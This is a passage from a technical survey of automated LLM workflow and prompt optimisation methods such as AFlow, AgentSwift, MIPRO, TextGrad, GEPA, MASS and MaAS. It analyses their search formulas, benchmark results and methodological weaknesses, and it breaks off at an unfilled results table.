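| Score | Exponential, with scores as percentages | Chance of selection, scores as percentages | Chance of selection, scores as fractions |
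|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.000 | 54.9% | 25.3% |
| 58 | 0.449 | 27.4% | 25.2% |
| 55 | 0.135 | 11.8% | 24.9% |
| 50 | 0.018 | 5.9% | 24.5% |

The last column shows the result if the program stores the same scores as 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50. The differences become a hundred times smaller, so every exponential is close to 1 and the search picks each of the four with nearly equal probability. The same α can therefore concentrate the search on the highest scorer or leave the ranking with almost no effect, depending on the scale of the scores.

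The AFlow paper does not specify the scale of the scores. Its printed log of a search on MATH records them as fractions, which would make selection almost uniform unless the program multiplies them by 100 first. The appendix swaps the two constants, giving λ = 0.4 and α = 0.2. With scores as percentages, this swap reduces the leader's chance of being selected from 55% to 38%.

### Two published searches

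On GSM8K, four edits turned the blank template into the best workflow. Rounds 2 and 3 each added an operator, and rounds 8 and 10 each changed a prompt. Several other edits failed. In round 5, the optimiser model added a review step that changed finished answers without reworking the problem, and accuracy fell. In round 14, it added a step to rephrase the question, but the rephrased versions focused too much on discount information, and accuracy fell. Both failures stayed in the history of the workflow that had been edited, so they would be available to the optimiser model if the search returned to that workflow.

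In the log for MATH, the blank template solved 48.7% of the validation problems. In round 2, the optimiser model added Programmer and a call that writes up the final answer, which raised the score to 52.4%. Round 3 added Ensemble and reached 52.8%. Round 5 added a detailed step-by-step solution to the answers that Ensemble compares and reached 55.1%, the highest score in the log. The resulting workflow makes six to eight model calls per problem.

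Some of these steps are too small to mean much. All the scores are multiples of 1/595, which fits 119 problems run five times each. If so, round 3 produced only two more correct answers in 595 attempts, yet AFlow recorded it as a success. The filter for problems with varying scores also probably removed few of them, since a fifth of the 617 MATH problems is about 123, close to 119.

In the log, edits with nearly the same description also got different scores. The optimiser model edited the round 2 workflow three times to add Ensemble and choose among several solutions, and the new versions scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. Three other edits, all of which added solutions by different approaches, scored exactly zero, probably because the program crashed or returned its answers in a form that the scorer could not read. The optimiser model made one of these edits in round 12 and proposed it again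 for the same workflow in round 16, when it ran and scored 52.1%. A recorded failure can therefore be due to a programming error rather than a poor idea.

The log also allows a rough check of the selection formula. The best workflow appeared in round 5, and in the next 14 rounds the search edited it only twice. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and scores as percentages, the formula would have selected it about six times. Swapping the two constants would give between four and five, and nearly uniform selection three or four. The search's choices look more like those of a rule that spreads its selections more evenly, but one search isn't enough to be sure.

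AFlow partly learns how to format answers for the scorer. In round 2 of the MATH search, the new prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a LaTeX box. Round 8 went back to the blank template and added Ensemble, but neither this instruction nor Programmer, and the score fell to 43.4%, below that of the template alone. The best workflow for HotpotQA ends with a call that cuts the answer to a bare name or phrase. F1 penalises extra words, so this call can raise the score even if the system finds no more correct answers. Learning the format is useful to someone who needs a particular one, but an engineer could get some of the same benefit by adding a line to the prompt of a plain call.

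### The original results

Zhang and colleagues compared AFlow with ADAS and six simpler methods, all with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. They averaged three test runs.

| Benchmark | Plain call | Self-consistency | ADAS | AFlow | AFlow's lead over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 | 4.6 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 3.1 |
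| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 | 5.8 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 | 4.3 |

AFlow's abstract reports a 5.7% improvement over earlier methods, and its main text reports a 19.5% improvement over automated ones. Both are relative gains. AFlow's average score of 80.3 is 4.3 percentage points above self-consistency's 76.0 (a 5.7% relative gain) and 13.1 points above ADAS's 67.2 (a 19.5% relative gain).

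Half of AFlow's total lead over self-consistency comes from the two programming benchmarks, where AFlow can use the Test operator but self-consistency has no access to tests. MBPP, where the lead is largest, has no separate public tests, so AFlow runs drafts on the first of each problem's tests. If the final scoring also includes that test, the workflow has already checked its answer against one of the tests used to score it. A hand-written workflow with the same test step would have been a fairer baseline, because this comparison can't separate the value of the search from the value of running code.

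The temperature setting may also have affected the comparison. Zhang and colleagues set GPT-4o-mini's temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers to one prompt nearly identical, but self-consistency relies on voting among different answers. If the baselines also ran at temperature 0, the setting would have weakened self-consistency, AFlow's closest competitor. It would also have limited AFlow's own workflows wherever they draft several answers from one prompt.

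ADAS scored below a plain call on five of the six benchmarks and on average. This is surprising because ADAS can start with chain of thought and self-consistency in its archive, and could return one of them if it found nothing better. Its best workflow for HotpotQA helps explain the low score. The workflow makes 14 calls. Three agents with different roles answer the question, two rounds of retrieval, checking and refinement follow, and a last call combines everything. The retrieval step prompts the model to fetch facts from a knowledge base, but its code is an ordinary model call with no search tool. Zhang and colleagues argue that the workflow keeps adding material to a problem that it should break into smaller questions.

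To test how much AFlow depends on its operators, Zhang and colleagues removed all of them except Custom and repeated the search on GSM8K. The best workflow scored 93.1%, compared with 93.5% with the full set and 92.8% for the best hand-designed method. The optimiser model wrote three prompts for solving the problem by algebra, by a diagram and by estimation, and a fourth for picking the best solution. The standard prompt for the optimiser model recommends ensembles and explains how they work, so the search had a strong hint, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an ensemble that AFlow developed independently. GSM8K also makes the value of operators hard to measure, since all these scores are within a point of a plain call.

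AFlow needs a score for every run, but open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Zhang and colleagues tried having GPT-4o score the output out of 20. The test task was to write a 20,000-word novel, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to do in a single call. After eight rounds, AFlow's workflow wrote an outline, character profiles and then the chapters, producing 27,000 words. Three human annotators gave the blank template 2 points and the final workflow 19.3. GPT-4o's scores were 12 and 20, which put the two in the same order but were far too high for the template. AFlow searched and tested on the same single request. The cost per round rose from half a cent to 86 cents.

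### Other executor models, and the comparison with GPT-4o

A workflow that AFlow finds with one executor model usually helps other models too. On HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues ran one search with GPT-4o-mini and another with DeepSeek-V2.5, then tested both workflows on four models.

| Executor model in the test | Plain call | Self-consistency | Workflow found with GPT-4o-mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
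|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

Every combination of workflow and model beat a plain call. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the workflow found for DeepSeek than with self-consistency, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that different models need different workflows. The evidence for this is thin, because with about 131 test problems, the 3.9-point gap between the two workflows on GPT-4o-mini is about five problems, and the gap on each of the other three models is one problem. GPT-4o, which already solved most of the problems with a plain call, gained the least. The better workflow raised its score by 2.3 points, or three problems.

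On HumanEval, two smaller models with AFlow workflows each beat a plain call to GPT-4o, which scored 93.89%, by one problem. DeepSeek-V2.5 with the workflow found for it reached 94.7% at 5.9% of GPT-4o's cost, and GPT-4o-mini with its own workflow reached the same score at 8.1%. The best-known claim about AFlow, that it lets smaller models outperform GPT-4o at 4.55% of the cost, refers to DeepSeek-V2.5 with the workflow found for GPT-4o-mini. That combination scored 93.90%, which the appendix describes as parity with GPT-4o.

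Most of the saving comes from using a cheaper model. A plain DeepSeek call cost only 2% as much as a plain GPT-4o call, and the workflow added 5.3 points but more than doubled DeepSeek's cost. The figures leave out the cost of the search. AFlow does better against self-consistency. With GPT-4o-mini, its workflow cost $0.05 for the whole test set, while self-consistency cost $0.18 and scored 3.1 points lower.

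### Predicting a score before running the workflow

AFlow runs every candidate five times on the validation set. Later methods try to reject weak candidates before running them. AgentSquare uses GPT-4o to predict an agent's score from the scores of earlier agents, which is cheaper than running the agent but still requires repeated calls to a large model. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller model to make the prediction.

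Li and colleagues' value model is a seven-billion-parameter language model that takes a description of the task and the agent and predicts the agent's score. Each agent consists of a workflow and three optional components, for memory, planning and tool use. To get training data, they first chose designs so that every pair of component choices appeared together at least once. They then added designs that a statistical model predicted would do very well or very badly, so that the value model had examples of both. They ran and scored 220 agents and used about 176 of them for training.

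AgentSwift's search edits an agent in three steps. An LLM first replaces one part with an alternative from a library, then writes a new version of a part, and finally adjusts a part in response to failed examples. Each step produces several candidates, and only the one the value model scores highest goes on to the next step. AgentSwift runs only the agent that comes out of the third step, so it considers many more designs than it tests. It adds new parts to the library for later rounds, whereas AFlow's set of operators is fixed.

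AgentSwift also changes AFlow's selection formula, replacing the score s with (1 − β)s + βu, where u is the absolute difference between the agent's actual and predicted scores. In an invented example with β = 0.3, agent A scores 0.60 after a prediction of 0.59, and agent B scores 0.55 after a prediction of 0.35. A's value is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.423, and B's is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.445. The search therefore favours B, whose score the value model predicted less accurately. Because u ignores the direction of the error, an agent that did much worse than predicted gets the same bonus as one that did better by the same amount.

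The value model's predictions had an average error of 0.053 to 0.055, depending on the base model, and their ranking of the agents had a correlation of about 0.90 with the true ranking. GPT-4o with a few examples had an average error of 0.089 and a correlation of 0.77. An error of five percentage points is small enough to reject poor designs, but choosing among good ones still requires real runs, since the whole improvement between rounds 2 and 5 of AFlow's MATH search was 2.7 points. The accuracy figures also come from a test set of only 22 agents, a tenth of the 220.

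With GPT-4o-mini and a limit of 60 evaluated agents per method, AgentSwift scored highest on all seven benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. These included household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping, travel planning and MATH.

| Method | ALFWorld | MATH | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51.2 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Self-consistency | 54.5 | 54.3 | 46.6 |
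| ADAS | 56.7 | 54.3 | 49.6 |
| AFlow | 61.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
| AgentSquare | 70.1 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| AgentSwift | 80.6 | 62.8 | 61.8 |

AgentSwift's reported average gain of 8.34% over the best competing method on each benchmark is a relative figure, equal to 4.9 percentage points. Predicting scores accounts for only part of the gain. AgentSwift starts with well-designed agents from AgentSquare, while AFlow starts with a blank template. AgentSwift can also add memory and planning, which both matter in a long household task. When Li and colleagues removed the step that swaps in parts from the library, the ALFWorld score fell from 80.6% to 73.9%. On MATH, removing the step that writes new parts lowered the score the most, from 62.8% to 56.2%, the same as AFlow's.

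Training the value model took 220 agents, nearly four times the number that a search may evaluate on one benchmark, so the model saves money only if it works for many tasks. Li and colleagues used 30 scored agents to adapt it to a new tool-use benchmark, which is far fewer than 220 but still more than AFlow evaluates in an entire search.

ADAS did better in the same experiments than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, it beat chain of thought on six of the seven benchmarks and trailed AFlow by only 1.9 points on MATH, compared with 20.8 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues gave ADAS up to 60 agents, while Zhang and colleagues gave it 30 rounds, which may explain some of the difference. AFlow led ADAS on six of the seven benchmarks in the later test, but by an average of 3.0 points rather than 13.1.

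## How are the prompts in a workflow optimised, and do they matter more than its structure?

AFlow edits prompts and code in the same search and gives each resulting workflow a single score, so it can't show how much of a gain came from the prompts. Other methods keep the structure fixed and improve only the prompts. Their main difficulty is deciding which prompt to change, because only the final answer has a score.

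### One score for several prompts

Suppose a workflow answers questions that require two documents. One call reads the first document and writes a search query for the second, and another call answers from what the search finds. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the query missed the right document or the last call misread it. A better query prompt may also not raise the score until the answering prompt uses the new documents.

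Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out how much each prompt contributes to a workflow's final score. They assume that an engineer has training questions and a way to score final answers, but no correct outputs for the steps in between. The simplest solution is to change one prompt at a time and see whether the score rises, but in their early tests this was considerably slower than the alternatives and no more effective. GPTSwarm's prompt optimiser avoids the problem by scoring each node on its own task, but this requires a measure of success for every node.

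### Searching over instructions and examples

*DSPy* (2023) introduced a way to program with language models in which an engineer declares each call's inputs and outputs, and a compiler writes the prompts. MIPRO, the optimiser that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built for DSPy, fills in the instructions and worked examples in every prompt.

MIPRO runs the workflow on training questions and keeps the runs whose final answers score well. The input and output of each call in those runs become candidate examples for that call's prompt, so nobody has to label the intermediate steps. A few of the examples may be bad, since a run can include a useless search and still end in a correct answer if the model didn't need the search.

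Another LLM then writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the workflow's code and some of the successful examples. There are too many combinations of candidates across the prompts to test them all, so MIPRO searches with a statistical model that predicts scores from past trials. It tries a combination on a small batch of questions, updates the model, and uses the model to choose the next combination. At intervals it takes the combination with the best average score so far and tests it on the full training set. At the end it returns the best of the combinations it has fully tested.

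The statistical model, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, compares the choices in good trials with those in bad ones. If the second candidate instruction for the query prompt appears in three of the four best trials and one of the four worst, for example, the search tries it more often. The version in MIPRO also considers choices together, which helps when two prompts work well only as a pair. But it can only choose among candidates written at the start, so it can't use what went wrong in a failed trial to write a new instruction.

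MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of seven workflows run with Llama 3 8B, by up to 13% in accuracy. Worked examples often brought the largest gains. Instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules, which a few examples may not cover.

### Passing criticism backwards

A score of 0 contains little information about what went wrong. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the score with written criticism and passed it back through the workflow from the last step to the first. The method is named by analogy with the gradients used to train neural networks, but it doesn't compute gradients.

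In a system with one prompt, TextGrad first has an LLM evaluate the answer and explain how to improve it. It then gives an LLM the prompt, the answer and this criticism to get advice on improving the prompt, and a third call rewrites the prompt using that advice. In a longer workflow, TextGrad uses the criticism of each step's output to criticise the steps before it. If several later steps use the same output, it collects the criticism from all of them. Each pass needs at most one extra model call per link in the workflow, plus the calls that rewrite the prompts.

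One of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' examples shows the kind of edit this produces. The table gives both prompts in shortened form.

| | Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Think step by step and put a number on the last line. | 77.8% |
| After | List every item with its quantity, add up the quantities, check that each item is relevant, and check the total again before giving a number. | 91.9% |

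The new prompt describes how to count objects, whereas the old one could have introduced almost any arithmetic question. The optimiser improved the score by making the prompt specific to the task. An engineer who had read a few of the questions might have written something similar.

Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-Based Agentic Systems*, argue that TextGrad leaves out necessary context because it generates feedback on each input to a step without using the step's other inputs. For example, an answer depends on both an instruction and a question, but TextGrad's feedback on the instruction isn't based on the question. The new instruction could then just repeat the correct answer to the previous question. Their method, semantic backpropagation, uses the neighbouring inputs when generating feedback, and accepts a set of new prompts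 only if they do better on a validation set.

With GPT-4o-mini running the workflow, semantic backpropagation scored 93.2% on GSM8K, compared with 78.2% for TextGrad. On the language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 82.5% and TextGrad scored 48.7%. Their scores on a programming benchmark were nearly the same, at 27.8% and 27.6%.

Semantic backpropagation's lead over TextGrad on GSM8K is mostly due to TextGrad's poor result. A plain call to GPT-4o-mini scored 92.7% on GSM8K in the AFlow experiments, so semantic backpropagation gained about half a point over using no workflow, and TextGrad made the system much worse. Wang and colleagues started from generic prompts and did not tell the system what form the answers should take, so part of the gap may come from formatting.

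Another experiment removed parts of the method one at a time on a harder test, a six-prompt workflow that judges whether political statements are true. The full method scored 71.2 ± 3.2% over five runs. Without the neighbouring inputs it scored 63.2 ± 4.1%, but the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 5 and could be chance. Without the validation check, accuracy fell to 49.2 ± 5.0%, about the level of guessing. The check is therefore the best-supported part of the method. An LLM's advice on a prompt is often wrong, and a system that always follows it can get steadily worse.

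### Evolving prompts from their failures

GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combines written feedback with an evolutionary search that keeps many versions of the prompts. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the workflow. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts, taking the prompts in turn.
2. Run the workflow on a few training questions and record every step, along with the score and any text from the scorer, such as an error message from a compiler.
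3. Show this record to an LLM, which works out what the prompt did wrong and rewrites it.
4. Run the new version on the same questions and discard it if the score has not improved.
5. Test a surviving version on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

GEPA has two ways of working out which prompt is responsible for a result. The LLM sees the whole run, so it can trace a failure to a particular step. GEPA also changes only one prompt at a time and compares the results before and after the change.

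GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate to edit also matters. It drops any candidate that another one equals or beats on every validation problem, then picks among the rest in proportion to the number of problems on which each has the best score. For example, if candidate A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, B solves only problem 4, and C solves problems 1 and 2, GEPA drops C, then picks A three times in four and B once in four. A search that always edited the highest scorer would never return to B, although B's prompts contain something that A's lack. With Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, GEPA's rule averaged 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always editing the best candidate and 48.8 for the starting prompts.

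Agrawal and colleagues publish a prompt from a two-document workflow like the one above. It began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned it into more than a page of instructions. According to these instructions, the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and the new query should look for what is still missing. One rule is to "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1." In the prompt's example, the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, so the query should name the region.

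On HotpotQA, the full set of new prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 38 to 69. The averages over six benchmarks are below. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights without changing the prompts.

| Method | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | – | 48.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| TextGrad | 59.1 | – |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 54.8 |
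| GEPA, also merging prompts from different candidates | 66.4 | 52.4 |

GEPA used an average of 3,936 runs of the workflow per benchmark, against 24,000 for GRPO, and most of GEPA's runs only compared candidate prompts. GRPO still scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 38% against GEPA's 32%. Prompts that GEPA produced for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score to 62.0, so much of their content applies to more than one model.

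The size of the gains depends on the starting point. The original query prompt only named its inputs and output, and HotpotQA alone accounts for 5.2 of the 12.2 points that GPT-4.1 Mini gained on average. An engineer's first serious attempt would probably have achieved some of that gain. TextGrad scored slightly above MIPROv2 here and did much better than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, which suggests that the ranking of these optimisers depends heavily on the setup.

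Prompts can also greatly reduce accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for instructions that lowered the score without contradicting the task. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a simple prompt. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the competition problems fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because it ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

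### Optimising prompts and structure in turn

MASS, from *Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025), optimises both the prompts and the structure of a workflow, so their contributions can be compared. It starts from a few building blocks, including voting, reflection, debate and running code, and works in three stages.

In its first stage, MASS optimises the prompts for each block separately. It uses MIPRO to improve a single agent's prompt, then builds the smallest version of each block around that agent and optimises the block's prompts too. The smallest debate block has two agents that answer and one that compares their answers.

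In the second stage, MASS searches for a structure. It divides each block's validation score by the score of the single optimised agent and turns these ratios into probabilities of using the block. If three blocks have ratios of 1.05, 1.00 and 0.95, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the search rarely uses a block that lowered the score. MASS then samples ten structures of up to ten agents, arranges the blocks in a fixed order, and keeps the structure that scores best. In the third stage, it optimises all the prompts in that structure together, because an agent's inputs may have changed since the first stage.

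With Gemini 1.5 Pro, MASS averaged 78.8 over eight benchmarks. Debate, the best hand-designed method, averaged 70.3, and ADAS averaged 69.7. Zhou and colleagues also measured the score after each stage. The table uses averages calculated from their individual scores, which differ by up to half a point from the averages they published.

| | MATH | HotpotQA | MBPP | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
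| Single agent, starting prompt | 62.3 | 57.0 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| Single agent, optimised prompt | 79.3 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Stage 1: best block with optimised prompts | 80.0 | 62.5 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Stage 2: best structure | 83.0 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Stage 3: prompts optimised together | 84.7 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 78.8 |

The ablation can't show whether prompts or structure matter more on average, because 6.2 of the 15.3 points gained come from the step between a single agent and the best block, which adds new agents and new prompts at once. Of the other points, 5.9 come from changes to prompts alone (the single agent's new prompt and the last stage) and 3.2 from the search for a structure. Prompts therefore contributed between 5.9 and 12.1 points, and structure between 3.2 and 9.4, depending on how the 6.2 points are divided.

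The effect of prompt optimisation differed between benchmarks. On MATH, optimising one agent's prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, and all the later steps together added about 5. On MBPP, it lowered accuracy slightly, and MASS's first stage then added 13 points. MASS could run code against public tests on MBPP, and the workflow it chose does so. This probably explains most of the 13-point gain, because a prompt can't give a model the results of tests that haven't been run.

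MATH also allows a fairly direct comparison of prompts within one structure. The workflow that MASS chose runs nine agents in parallel and takes a vote, the same structure as the self-consistency baseline. The baseline scored 77.3% and MASS 84.7%, so about 7 points came from the prompts. On DROP, MASS chose a vote among five agents and scored 90.5, while self-consistency with nine answers scored 74.1. Part of this difference is probably due to formatting, since the optimised prompt asks for the final number alone.

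The choice of prompt optimiser made a similar difference. With Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, MASS scored 73.3% with an optimiser that writes only instructions, 78.2% with one that selects worked examples, and 81.0% with MIPRO, which does both. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues found that instructions alone can do better, which they attribute to newer models following detailed instructions more reliably.

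Some of the winning prompts are odd. The DROP prompt includes MIPRO's notes on the dataset and a warning that a wrong number will interrupt a live news broadcast. Zhou and colleagues kept the notes because they improved the score. A high-scoring prompt may contain text that no engineer would think to write, and it's hard to tell which parts help.

Zhou and colleagues compared MASS with GPTSwarm as well, using the version of GPTSwarm from the AgentPrune experiments.

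| Base model | Method | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Single agent with chain of thought | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| | GPTSwarm | 76.0 | 85.0 |
| | MASS | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Single agent with chain of thought | 66.7 | 75.7 |
| | GPTSwarm | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| | MASS | 81.0 | 84.7 |

They conclude that learning the links makes a system cheaper more than it makes it accurate, and that prompts contributed more. GPTSwarm's results fit this view, since it lost to a single agent in three of the four comparisons. But MASS also changed the structure, and on HumanEval it could run code, so its lead can't be credited to prompts alone. The test sets for these two benchmarks had 100 problems each, so one point is one problem.

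### Patterns in 28,568 workflows

A search such as AFlow tests many workflows and returns one. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept all the tested workflows and looked for features that the better ones shared. They completed 1,701 AFlow searches on 30 kinds of logic puzzle, such as Sudoku and mazes, with 20 workflows per search. They then removed workflows that could not run and four kinds of puzzle that no workflow solved, which left 28,568 workflows on 26 kinds of puzzle.

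GPT-5.4 optimised the workflows, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano ran them. Six operators replaced AFlow's usual ones, including one that runs agents independently in parallel and combines their answers, one that has agents debate, and one that has them take turns adding to a shared document. The agents had no tools, and a program checked every answer, so neither web searches nor an LLM judge could affect the scores.

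An LLM agent then wrote and tested code to extract features from the workflows, such as the first operator or the length of the prompts. Over 300 trials, it looked for small sets of features that predicted the scores. Cadet and colleagues checked the most promising features on searches they had set aside, using the 13 puzzles where design features could predict the score at all. For each puzzle, they subtracted the average score of workflows without a feature from the average of those with it. The table gives the median difference across the puzzles, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

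| Feature | Searches used to find it | Searches set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with isolated parallel agents | −0.036 | −0.045 |
| Uses a shared document | +0.072 | +0.135 |
| Prompts longer than the puzzle's median | +0.073 | +0.118 |
| More slots for inserting context into prompts | +0.102 | +0.059 |

These differences all went in the same direction in the new searches. Cadet and colleagues suggest that isolated agents make errors that a single combining step can't resolve, which agrees with earlier work by Kim and colleagues on scaling agent systems. Cadet and colleagues link the shared document's success to the information that agents lose when they exchange messages.

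The effect of the shared document is probably smaller than the +0.135 in the abstract. That figure comes from the held-out searches, where only ten of the 13 puzzles had enough workflows for the comparison. The original searches gave a median effect of +0.072 across all 13 puzzles and +0.138 on those ten, so the apparent increase comes from dropping three puzzles where the effect was small. The abstract also presents +0.135 as a lead over debate, but the comparison group contains every workflow without a shared document. Workflows with a shared document averaged 0.23, compared with 0.18 for those with debate, and cost nearly twice as much to run.

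The other two effects also have alternative explanations. All agents ran at temperature 0, and the sample code for the optimiser model repeats one prompt for every agent, so isolated agents might do better with some randomness or with different prompts. Prompt length may partly reflect how far the search had progressed. AFlow tends to edit its best workflows, so later workflows inherit good designs and may also accumulate text. Cadet and colleagues noticed that the round number predicted the score and excluded it from the feature search, but prompt length could still act as a proxy for it. They don't claim that longer prompts themselves improve results.

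To compare prompts with structure, researchers measured how well each set of features predicts scores, using R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for. Features of the structure gave an R² of 0.521, and adding features of the prompts raised it to 0.638. This is good evidence that prompts contain information that structure doesn't, but it doesn't show which matters more. The predictions could also use the type of puzzle and its difficulty, which may account for much of the 0.521, and the larger set had 27 features, while the smaller had 8.

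Prompt features and structural features also overlap. The prompt for an agent that writes to a shared document has slots for the problem, the document, the agent's number and the round, while the prompt for an isolated parallel agent has a slot only for the problem. The number of slots therefore partly reflects the workflow's structure. To separate the effects, an experimenter would have to assign prompts and structures independently, but these workflows come from a search that chose both.

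The held-out searches used the same 20 puzzles at each difficulty level as the original searches, so they show that the patterns recur when the search is run again, but not whether they hold on new puzzles. The study also can't show whether the patterns hold for other model families or for agents with tools.

### Workflows against one call to GPT-5.4

Cadet and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one attempt at each puzzle, without a workflow, and highlight several puzzles on which workflows of smaller models did far better. On a navigation puzzle, GPT-5.4 solved 10%, while they report an average of 89% for the workflows. However, the average for this puzzle is 56% in their table of all the workflows, and the averages for the other puzzles are also lower there. The higher figures may cover only a selection, such as the best workflow from each search.

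GPT-5.4 beat the average workflow on 17 of the 26 puzzles. Its solve rate averaged 24% across the puzzles, compared with 17% for the workflows. A single call to GPT-5.4-mini, one of the two models used in the workflows, also beat the average workflow on ten puzzles.

For each type of puzzle, the best workflow beat GPT-5.4, but it was the best of roughly 700 to 1,200, each tested on 20 puzzles of one difficulty level. GPT-5.4's score covers all the levels, so some of the best workflow's lead may come from an easier set. GPT-5.4 also had only one attempt, while a workflow could make up to 20 calls. A fairer test would let GPT-5.4 make as many calls, for example to check its answer or to vote among several, and would run the chosen workflows on new puzzles.

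## How can a system build a different workflow for each query?

AFlow and MASS run the same workflow on every query in a task. A workflow built to handle the hard queries wastes calls on the easy ones, and it may still lack a step that some of the hard ones need. Query-level design tries to avoid both problems.

Suppose one call is enough for 80 of every 100 queries, and the other 20 need a ten-call workflow. Running the ten-call workflow on all 100 takes 1,000 calls. A system that recognised the hard queries would need only 80 + 200 = 280. If it mistook five hard queries for easy ones, it would save another 45 calls but could get five more answers wrong. The benefit therefore depends on how well the system can judge a query's difficulty before answering it.

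Queries can also differ in kind. In the MaAS paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that no single system is best for both the file-reading and the web-search questions in GAIA.

Some methods switch parts of a fixed design on or off for each query, some write a workflow before the run, and some keep editing it during the run. Yue and colleagues note that a method with more freedom can add a missing check or tool, but its workflows are harder to validate and its costs are harder to control.

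### Sampling a workflow from a supernet

MaAS builds a workflow of up to four layers. In each layer it can use one or more operators, including a direct call, chain of thought, self-consistency with five answers, a debate, self-refinement, and an ensemble that ranks the answers of three agents. Another operator, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools such as web search. MaAS can also choose early exit, which ends the workflow.

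A small network called the controller scores the operators available in each layer, based on numerical representations of the query and of the operators chosen in earlier layers. MaAS adds operators from the highest score down until their scores total more than 0.3. It therefore uses one operator when the top score alone exceeds 0.3, and several otherwise.

Training maximises the familiar objective E[ R − λC ], with C measured in tokens. For each training query, MaAS draws four workflows, runs them, and gives workflow k the weight

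mₖ = uₖ / Σu − λ · cₖ / Σc

Here uₖ is the workflow's success on the query and cₖ is its cost. Workflows with larger weights become more likely. Suppose the four workflows cost 1, 5, 1 and 5 cents, only the first two answer correctly, and λ is 0.01. Their weights are 0.499, 0.496, −0.001 and −0.004. Since 0.01 is the largest λ that Zhang and colleagues used, cost can change a weight by at most 0.01. Cost mainly separates workflows that are equally correct. Such ties are most common on easy queries.

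MaAS also changes the operators themselves. An LLM reads the results and proposes new prompts, temperatures or internal steps, much as TextGrad does for prompts.

### One easy and one hard query

Zhang and colleagues publish the controller's scores for several mathematics problems. An easy one asks how many positive integers below 103 have an odd number of divisors. In the first layer, the direct call scores 0.36, which is above the 0.3 threshold, so MaAS adds nothing else to that layer. In the second layer, early exit scores highest, at 0.37, so the whole workflow is one model call.

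The hard problem starts with the number 4 on a whiteboard. Each rainfall multiplies it by 2/3 and each snowfall by 3/5, and the task is to find the result after five rainfalls and four snowfalls.

| Layer | Highest scores | Early-exit score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-consistency 0.24, ReAct 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 2 | ReAct 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Ensemble 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Self-refinement 0.33 | 0.02 |

In the first layer, neither leading operator reaches 0.3 alone, so MaAS uses both. With the operators as first defined, the workflow makes at least ten model calls before refinement begins: five for self-consistency, three for the ensemble and at least one for each ReAct step. A single call might also have found the answer, 4 × (2/3)⁵ × (3/5)⁴ = 128/1875, so it isn't clear that the problem needs this many.

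### What MaAS gains, and where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues compared MaAS with 14 other methods, all running on GPT-4o-mini. They also limited AFlow's optimiser to GPT-4o-mini, whereas the original AFlow experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives the original AFlow scores.

| Benchmark | Plain call | Self-consistency | AFlow (rerun) | MaAS | AFlow (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
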